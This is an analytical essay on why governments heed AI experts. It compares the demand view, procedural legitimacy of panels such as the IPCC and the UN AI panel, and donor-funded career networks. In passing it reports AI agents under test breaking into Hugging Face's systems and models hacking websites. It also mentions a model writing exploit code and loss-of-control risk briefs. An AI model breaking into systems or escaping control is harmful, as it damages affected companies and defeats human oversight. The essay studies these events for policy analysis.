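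An expert assessment did lie behind the directive, but it came from a company's researchers rather than the bodies that governments had set up for this purpose. Its findings seem modest. iTnews reported that with Amazon's method, Fable identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were just as capable. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was hardly neutral. But the directive contained no details of the security concern, so outsiders cannot check whether officials had a better reason.

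Officials and their allies mostly talked about how Anthropic had behaved. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and Tom's Hardware reported that he denied any link to the government's earlier disputes with the company. In one of those disputes, the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

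Technical judgement may have played a part. One official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the government acted against Fable and left GPT-5.5 alone. Even so, the episode fits the demand view better than it fits Haas's theory, because officials made little use of the CAISI tests they had but responded within a day to calls from Amazon and other companies.

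Government testers had a larger part in ending the suspension. Anthropic added a safeguard that blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report. CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Without CAISI's verdict, the suspension might have lasted longer, but a favourable verdict was also useful to officials who were looking for a way to end it.

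The cause of the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between Trump and six technology companies, is harder to establish. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls and an external auditor for each company. Because it is voluntary, no company has to appoint an auditor. The accord followed both expert reports and a summer of AI security incidents, which some of the reports covered, so the order of events can't show which mattered more. The incidents may explain why the White House acted when it did, and the evaluators' work may explain why the text mentions an auditor. Dated drafts could show who proposed that clause.

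### What the experts had ready

Officials can only choose from options that somebody has worked out, and experts can do that work while nobody in power is interested. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends that they do so in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She accepts that political interest rises and falls, and suggests arguing for AI safety more persuasively and looking for policies that also serve officials' other goals. She also says experts should draft plans, such as a blueprint for a law that can't pass today, before an incident or a startling new capability renews politicians' interest.

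Leicht made a similar case for building institutions in December 2024. He argued that safety advocates had strengthened their opponents by pushing for binding rules too early, and that the government institutes were the main success of the period. He expected the institutes' recommendations to "carry a lot of weight" once the risks became more concrete.

Leicht's prediction held up well in Britain. When Burnham turned to AI in November 2026, UK AISI sent him a letter that he chose to read out, and its technology chief was already advising him. The prediction held up less well in the United States, where the hacking ability of Mythos made the risk concrete and officials listened first to Amazon. Leicht had foreseen part of the reason, warning that the American institute was vulnerable because it came out of a contentious policy, Biden's executive order on AI.

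The American institute's work may still have had an effect. Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days. CAISI already had testing arrangements with developers, and some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's job to a new group, according to Hindustan Times. The administration seems to have adopted the institute's practice while pushing it aside. If so, the experts helped shape the policy but had little say over its timing or who ran it. But security officials might have thought of testing models early without anyone's example.

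Being ready can have drawbacks for experts. Whittlestone warns against presenting safety policies under false pretences and wants proposals that "genuinely" serve officials' other aims. But an institute that depends on officials' interest has a reason to study what they care about. UK AISI kept its funding and access, and it no longer focuses on bias.

### What the demand view predicts

If governments choose which experts to heed, experts' influence should change when officials or their priorities change, even if the evidence stays the same. A new government could demote an institute within months, and an alarmed government could restore its standing just as quickly. Experts on cyberattacks would have more influence than experts on bias when security officials are in charge. Officials would also be more willing to support testing than publication of the results, because private results leave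 them freer to decide what to do.

If governments choose which experts to heed, agreement among experts should matter little by itself. Governments would usually reject a measure that experts agree on if it would slow economic growth or weaken the armed forces. When experts are divided, officials would side with whichever faction suits them. Haas also expected politics to decide when experts are divided, so only cases where experts agree can distinguish the two theories.

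A permanent legal mandate for CAISI would also test the demand view. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. If the demand view is right, a law could protect the centre's existence, but an unsympathetic administration could still appoint a weak director and ignore the findings. If CAISI kept changing decisions under such an administration, that would be strong evidence against the view.

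Any of these tests is fair only if researchers establish what officials wanted before the advice arrived. Otherwise they can explain any outcome by inferring what officials wanted from whether they followed the advice. Earlier speeches, manifestos and budgets can help. The best evidence against the view would be a government whose experts persuaded it to do something it had publicly opposed. The Trump administration promised to regulate AI lightly and then imposed export controls on two American models, but the warning that prompted the controls came from Amazon, which was not an appointed adviser on AI risk.

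## The case that fair procedure gives a panel its authority

Officials acted on Amazon's warning about Fable within a day, but a panel of academics can't expect such a quick response. Its readers include governments that distrust one another, and few of them have staff who could check its findings. They can more easily find out who chose the members, who paid for the work and whether the panel listened to anyone who disagreed. Scholars in science studies, which examines how people come to accept scientific claims, think a panel's authority depends heavily on these facts. In their view, governments believe a panel when they accept its way of working as competent, relevant and fair.

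### The line between science and politics

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientific committees that advise two American regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. The regulators' questions were seldom purely scientific. A laboratory can test whether a chemical gives rats cancer, but whether the result justifies limiting people's exposure also depends on how much doubt a regulator should tolerate. Jasanoff concluded that advice held up best when scientists and officials negotiated where science ended and policy began. Their aim was what she called "serviceable truth", knowledge sound enough for scientists to accept and officials to act on, which also assures people exposed to a risk that their interests have not been sacrificed to the pursuit of certainty.

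The sociologist Thomas Gieryn showed in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) that scientists draw the line between science and non-science partly to win authority, and that they move it depending on whom they are competing with. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall told the public that science, unlike religion, was practical and based on facts. When his rivals were engineers, he described science as a search for truth that needed no practical use to justify it.

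The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its role in its first report as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This limit lets governments that disagree about regulation accept the same findings. But the panel also calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and a government that opposes UN involvement in AI is unlikely to regard that judgment as scientific.

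David Guston coined the term "boundary organisation" for a body that, as he described it in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), includes people from both science and politics, answers separately to each, and produces documents that both can use. One example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress and had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats on its board. Guston thought it stayed neutral by working through partisan differences in each study, so that either party could use the result. Congress still closed the office in 1995, after Republicans won control.

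David Cash and colleagues, Guston among them, proposed three tests for expert advice in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003):

- credibility: the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate
- salience: the advice is relevant to what decision-makers need to know
- legitimacy: the people who produced it were unbiased, respected the differing values of those affected, and treated opposing views fairly.

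They argued that advice tends to fail if its audience finds it badly lacking in any of the three, and that improving one often weakens another. For example, if lobby groups join a drafting committee, the result may look fairer but less scientific.

Advice can also fail mainly because it lacks legitimacy. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, ranked countries by their greenhouse gas emissions and put Brazil, China and India among the five largest emitters. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists, replied in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They disputed some of the data, but their main complaint was that the ranking was unfair. It took little account of population and counted methane from a poor farmer's rice field the same way as exhaust from a rich country's cars.

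People in different countries disagree about what makes experts trustworthy. Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005), a comparison of biotechnology politics in three countries, found that Americans tended to test experts through open challenge, the British to trust people with a record of public service, and Germans to want every relevant group represented. A global panel has to satisfy all of these expectations.

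### Three panels compared

The model for a global panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help to choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Oweke has represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

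The International AI Safety Report began with one government, Britain, which appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it after the Bletchley summit. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers kept control of the text. They published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. UK AISI, a government body that tests AI models, houses the secretariat and so supports a panel that reviews research on testing.

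| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Governments elect a bureau, which picks authors from nominations by governments and observer organisations | Britain chose the chair; governments and international bodies nominated advisers | The secretary-general proposes 40 people; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers | The panel itself |
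| Reporting cycle | Six to seven years | About a year, with updates | Annual, with thematic briefs |
| Funding | Mostly voluntary contributions from governments | The British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Conflicts of interest | Confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews | Published list of contributors' affiliations | Members must declare interests, but the July report contains no declarations |
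| Dissent | Standard terms for confidence; governments can have objections recorded | Text describes where experts disagree | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |

Governments that approve a summary line by line find it harder to disown later, but they can also remove what they dislike. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, delegates cut figures from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by national income, although the figures stayed in the longer report. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write the report, complained that the result was really a summary by policymakers. The AI panels avoid this problem and report much faster, but no minister has agreed to any of their findings.

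The two AI panels also overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its central idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late.

### From a vague resolution to a warning

The UN panel's members started without detailed rules because governments could not agree on how it should operate. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel. The governments passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures.

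The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, but delegates emphasized different priorities in their speeches. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for help in building expertise and for meaningful participation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, stressed scientific independence. In Cash's terms, the Group of 77 and China cared most about legitimacy and salience, and the EU cared most about credibility.

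More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two from any country.

In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of members. Its delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but thought the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank, might create a conflict of interest. Britain voted for the list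 and urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing disagreements.

Britain was asking for better procedures, which could have answered Ukraine's objection. But the United States objected to the UN doing this work at all, and no procedure could have resolved that.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. According to the report's official page, its central warning is that safeguards are failing to keep pace with what AI can do. The report also lists questions the panel could not answer with confidence, including how AI will affect jobs, how much it helps private groups make biological weapons,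 and whether existing governance measures work.

In the press release, the co-chairs did more than summarise evidence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Ressa as saying that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". She may be right, but that is partly a political judgement, and a government that disagrees with it has a reason to doubt the panel's neutrality.

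Delegates had five days to read the report before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. The UN had offered the report as a common scientific starting point for the talks, but the Dialogue can't make rules, so a warm reception would not have committed anyone to anything.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject of safeguards on 21 September, when it released its first thematic brief. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The panel said in its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the brief did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel published an "advance unedited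 version" of the brief, timed for the week when world leaders gathered in New York. Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

### Independence and disagreement

Two days after the Geneva meeting opened, researchers at Sweden's Umeå University published the fullest criticism of the panel so far. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) questioned the panel's independence from both industry and governments. The panel had named its donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they attached, and it had published no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to do something similar. They added that missing declarations are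 not evidence of capture.

The panel does not seem to have replied to them directly, but the FAQ, written before the report came out, answers some of their questions. Members must disclose any potential financial, professional or personal conflict of interest. The panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so governments have little room to edit the text as they edit IPCC summaries.

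The FAQ is less reassuring about industry, because outsiders can't see the declarations to check them. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. A tie to a donor doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, but it is a reason why a promise of private disclosure may not be enough.

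The secretariat is another difficulty. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates it, although Oweke reports that governments did not want to give that office the job, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The panel has some protection, since the staff who help with drafting answer to its members on matters of substance. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation, and pooled funding that would make it harder to connect any one donor with a particular report.

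They also accuse the panel of understating disagreement. The General Assembly asked it to document both consensus and dispute, but in its disclaimer the panel says only that the report represents a "broad consensus". The criticism is fair, though the panel acknowledges more uncertainty than the critics suggest. On jobs, for example, it cites both an American study that found employment falling among young workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data showing almost no effect. But readers can't tell how many members accept a given claim about AI deceiving its users, or why the others don't.

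In September, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. He said experts still disagree about the extrapolations, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A future report could mark which of its claims are extrapolations and how many members support each one.

### Whose evidence, and which risks

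The panel warned that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel then relied on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate, whose accuracy is also disputed, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel's mandate is to review existing research, so it couldn't run its own tests, but it could have said where each important figure came from and how far it trusted the source.

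The critics also say the report puts advanced AI and catastrophic risk first and gives less attention to everyday harms and inequality. This complaint is weaker, because three of the report's eight headline findings are about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, or about countries and languages that AI leaves behind. Another is about human rights, including children's rights. The publicity fits the complaint better, since its central warning is that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The critics have a stronger case when they ask the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics, because without an explanation readers may suspect that prominent members chose their own research interests.

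The critics also thought the panel had undervalued existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. They fear that governments may turn to improvised interventions, like the June directive against Anthropic, if they come to see these rules as useless.

In October, three of the critics, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's brief on Hugging Face had treated a company's failure of oversight mainly as a technical failure to give AI the right goals. This is the kind of boundary dispute that Gieryn described. Machine-learning researchers are the natural experts if the problem is the AI's goals, and the remedy is better training, but if the problem is a careless company, governments need lawyers and regulators, and OpenAI may owe damages.

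The panel gives both explanations in its announcement. It says the immediate lesson is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, then calls the way companies train agents the more serious concern. Both explanations can be true, because a careless company can also train an agent badly. But which one gets more emphasis affects what a government does first, and the panel's evidence about one incident can't settle which one should.

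The critics disclosed interests of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, has received money from Omidyar Network, whose fund is also one of the panel's donors.

### Has acceptance changed policy?

The UN panel is too new for a full test, but events in late 2026 give some clues. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and called for independent supervision, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Diplomats usually settle such texts before leaders arrive, so the brief probably came too late to shape the declaration, unless panel members had shared drafts.

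At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. In an interview the week before, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI Safety*, Goldberg asked Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, what had prompted the summit. Gill cited incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and a surge of concern among governments. He said 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from close to 50 a year earlier. He did not mention the panel. The panel's explanation of the incidents may still have influenced some of those speeches, but the incidents alone could account for the surge.

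The IPCC has a much longer record. Frank Biermann, in *Institutions for Scientific Advice* (2002), studied how India received global environmental assessments. He argued that the assessments had little influence there while few Indian experts took part, and that giving developing countries a larger role made the IPCC easier to accept. This supports the procedural view, since who did the work changed as well as what they found.

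However, governments that accept the same report can choose different policies. In *Climate Change and Knowledge Politics* (2007), Reiner Grundmann compared Germany and the United States, which had access to the same IPCC assessments. Germany adopted ambitious climate targets and the United States did not. Grundmann attributed much of the difference to domestic politics, including which scientists became prominent in the media. The IPCC's procedures were the same for both countries, so they can't explain the difference.

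The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming is an even closer test. Delegates approved its summary line by line in October. At UN climate talks in Poland that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report, agreeing only to take note of it. They had accepted the summary's wording of the science, but not what other governments wanted to do about it.

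Britain did act on the IPCC report. A week after its publication, ministers asked the government's statutory climate advisers whether to tighten the national target for 2050. The advisers said yes, and in June 2019 Parliament changed the target from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero. But ministers had announced in April 2018, six months before the report came out, that they would seek this advice. Governments had also requested the report when they adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) describes how the 1.5°C goal sent scientists hurrying to study a target that many had not expected. In this case politicians asked for the report and the advice, and a trusted panel gave them an answer they could use.

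Haas, whose theory of shared beliefs also explains such panels, thought the IPCC's close ties to governments were a weakness. In *When does power listen to truth?* (2004), he argued that science has more influence when scientists develop it independently of policy. The ozone assessments fit his argument fairly well. Scientists write and review them without line-by-line government approval, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times on the scientists' advice. The comparison shows that experts can help change a treaty without government approval of their reports, but not that such approval holds experts back, because ozone was also a much cheaper problem to solve than climate change.

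These cases support a modest version of the procedural view. Fair procedure can lead suspicious governments to accept a panel's findings, and a minister who already wants to act can then cite findings that governments have accepted. None of the cases shows that fair procedure led an unwilling government to act.

### What to look for in 2027

The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If the procedural view is right, publishing working rules, declarations of interest and minority opinions before then should make the report more widely accepted, even if its findings barely change. Critics who care about procedure would be expected to object less. If they object just as strongly, they probably disagree with the panel's priorities.

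The overlap between the two AI panels allows a better comparison. If fair procedure gives a panel its authority, then when both panels make the same claim on the same evidence, developing countries should be more likely to cite the UN panel than the report Britain started, because they had a larger part in creating the UN panel. Researchers should look for these citations in national laws, strategies and parliamentary debates, since UN documents tend to cite other UN documents anyway.

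The procedural view can also be tested when a panel admits disagreement. Haas expects divided experts to lose influence, but on the procedural view, a panel that reports its divisions honestly could gain trust, particularly among governments that suspect it of hiding dissent. Suppose that in 2027 the panel publishes a minority opinion on whether AI agents are likely to escape human control. If governments then cite the rest of the report more often, the procedural view gains support. If they cite the minority opinion mainly to justify doing nothing, Haas was right that division reduces a panel's influence.

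The United States is the hardest case, because its objection in February was to the UN's role. If it started using the panel's findings after the panel published its rules, with the same leaders and priorities, that would be strong evidence for the procedural view. The demand view would be a better explanation if the change came only after an election or a serious incident.

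## The case that funding and career networks spread one community's ideas

Some critics think that who funded AI experts and how they entered the field explains their influence better than evidence or procedure does. In their account, a small community came to believe that advanced AI might escape human control and even kill everyone. Donors who shared this belief paid for organisations, training and posts, and members of the community took jobs in companies, universities and government. By the time ministers wanted advice on AI risk, many of the people who could give it came from that community. An expert's declaration of interests can reveal that she owns shares in an AI company, but it is less likely to reveal who paid for her training, what drew her to the subject, or how many of her colleagues took the same route.

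Haas also thought experts gain influence by taking government posts, but he expected officials to offer the posts because they needed the experts' knowledge. On the network view, a donor may pay for the post before officials know they want an expert.

Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the causes where money and work will do the most good. The best known, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups preparing for advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which at least shows that a grant doesn't rule out criticism.

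According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a post on the EA movement's forum, a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The post attributes much of this growth to active recruiting and training. But it also encourages readers to take up recruiting, so it may overstate the recruiters' role.

### How the community forms its beliefs

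Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues made the academic case in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024). An epistemic culture consists of the habits and arrangements through which a field produces knowledge. To learn how the AI safety community sustains itself, the researchers traced the origins of its main ideas and then examined four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

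Forums and career advice draw people into the community. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads about superintelligence and follows debates on forums. She decides to spend her career on the risks and takes a job building language models. She then realises that this community is also shaping how journalists and policymakers think about AI. Forums can also restrict who takes part. Transformer reports that a researcher who wants to join the AI Alignment Forum needs the trust of existing members, and that working on the subject professionally isn't enough.

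Forecasters estimate when the AI developments people worry about might arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody would be able to afford to train an AI system that could transform the economy, basing the computing power it would need on the human brain. A foundation can use such an estimate to decide how fast to spend, and a student can use it to decide whether to finish a PhD. It can also affect how people do research. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might not want to stand around writing papers.

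According to *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology conference paper, safety researchers make speculative risks tangible with stress tests, small artificial worlds and "existence proofs", which are demonstrations that a behaviour is possible. Such a demonstration is real evidence, but officials can't tell from it how often the behaviour will occur outside the laboratory.

Prize competitions pay people to work on the community's questions. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The fund was paying people to disagree with its estimates, but they had to argue about the probabilities it had chosen, so someone who thought the worst danger was discrimination in hiring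 had nothing to enter.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. For example, a forecast might persuade a student to change careers, and her later papers might become evidence for the next forecast. The researchers conclude that the spread of community members across industry, academia and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI", in the words of Princeton CITP, the research centre where Ahmed presented the work.

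### From belief to policy

Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's own activities, not the drafting of laws, so their study can't show whether the community's input changed what governments decided. It also can't easily distinguish people the community persuaded from those who joined because they were already worried. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, another post on the EA forum, doubted that the movement had brought its ideas into the mainstream, arguing that films such as *The Terminator* had done so decades earlier.

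The collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, in November 2022 is a rough test of how much the money mattered. Ahmed said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had begun the study because she expected his money to boost a tight-knit community. She had also asked her co-authors why the work would matter if the community dissolved within a year. The community lost one of its richest donors but became more prominent, and Britain held the Bletchley summit in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the month FTX failed, and that probably did more than any grant to interest governments. Still, other donors had already paid for organisations with staff and proposals, so money may have determined who was ready when governments became interested.

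Some legal texts contain the community's ideas. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety includes protection from discrimination, with SB 1047, a California bill aimed mainly at preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang connects the bill's idea of safety with the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe. But President Biden's executive order on AI used the word "safe" for matters ranging from civil rights to biosecurity, so officials can evidently adopt the community's vocabulary without its beliefs.

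Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, found similarly mixed evidence in a roadmap from a bipartisan group of senators. The roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation but also had a section on safeguarding against AI risks.

### Fellows in Washington

The most concrete evidence is Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon wrote that the fellows were already involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI.

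The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, selects and trains these fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million more in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that nonprofits with EA ties spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. The Good Ventures grant makes that figure plausible, but Horizon also places people outside Congress.

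Horizon's programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy by the end of 2025, according to its annual review (quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*). Fellows get one or two years of funding for a full-time post, according to a notice at Rutgers. Their hosts have included the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, and the Senate Commerce Committee. Horizon says over 90 per cent of its alumni have since taken full-time jobs in policy and government (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal*, 2026). Some of them would surely have gone into policy anyway.

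These numbers show that the fellows had access, but not what they believed or what they changed. Horizon matches fellows with host organisations, and an office that takes an AI fellow is probably interested in AI already. If the office later writes an AI bill, the fellow may have had little to do with it. A researcher could learn more by comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

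The network also reaches the government institutes. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, before he became head of safety at what is now CAISI. Transformer reports that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. But a government post isn't necessarily secure. Collin Burns was CAISI's director for four days.

Ahmed thinks the network also spreads its ideas through journalism. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropists pay to place fellows in major newsrooms, some of whom already hold the community's beliefs about AI when they arrive. She also says that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the safety field. Readers may therefore mistake the field's views for a consensus.

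### Accusations from the left and the right

Ahmed and other academic critics complain that the focus on extinction crowds out attention to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Conservatives have used some of the same facts to make a different complaint. The Daily Caller News Foundation, retelling Bordelon's report, called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing billionaire-backed philanthropic organization" and said it was funding a vast network to shape AI policy.

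In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture here means using rules to hold back competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53, the Californian law his company had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million. The exemption weakens Sacks's charge, because a company trying to hold back start-ups would want them to bear the cost of the law. Anthropic might still gain if customers came to see it as the responsible developer, but that would be much less serious than regulatory capture.

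Horizon has responded mainly by describing itself as nonpartisan. According to fundsforNGOs, it says it takes no corporate or government money. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), it says its purpose is to supply government with people who understand technology. Refusing corporate money addresses one kind of conflict of interest, but not the complaint that the philanthropists who fund it have views of their own.

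Some people inside the movement conceded part of the criticism. In a discussion of *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter thought it worth discussing whether EA funders' strategy of working inside AI companies created problems. The commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore, who had written that many EA institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence.

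Ahmed's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection with EA. That is a problem whatever one thinks of AI risk, because officials can't take a connection into account if they don't know about it.

### Paying for ideas is normal

Defenders can reply that every policy field has donors. Since 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run fellowships that place scientists in Congress, and Politico reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. If donor-funded posts discredit AI safety, the same objection applies to much of the other expertise in Washington.

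Opponents of AI regulation also have plenty of money. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that by 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch were backing a loose campaign against strict rules. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Coefficient Giving's $205 million is larger than either sum, but covers a longer period and goes to research and training rather than campaign advertising.

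Industry money can also fund ideas. The board of the Searchlight Institute, a think tank that has urged Democrats to regulate AI lightly, includes a donor with a stake in Nvidia, according to Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026).

The safety network has not always persuaded even sympathetic politicians. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said in 2023 that the most advanced AI systems had him "freaked out". A year later he co-chaired the House AI Task Force and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on them. He told Politico that he would need to know what threat or harm a law was meant to stop. Lobbyists may have influenced him, but the reason he gave was that nobody had convincingly explained how the systems would cause harm. Haas thought it was the role of experts to provide such causal explanations.

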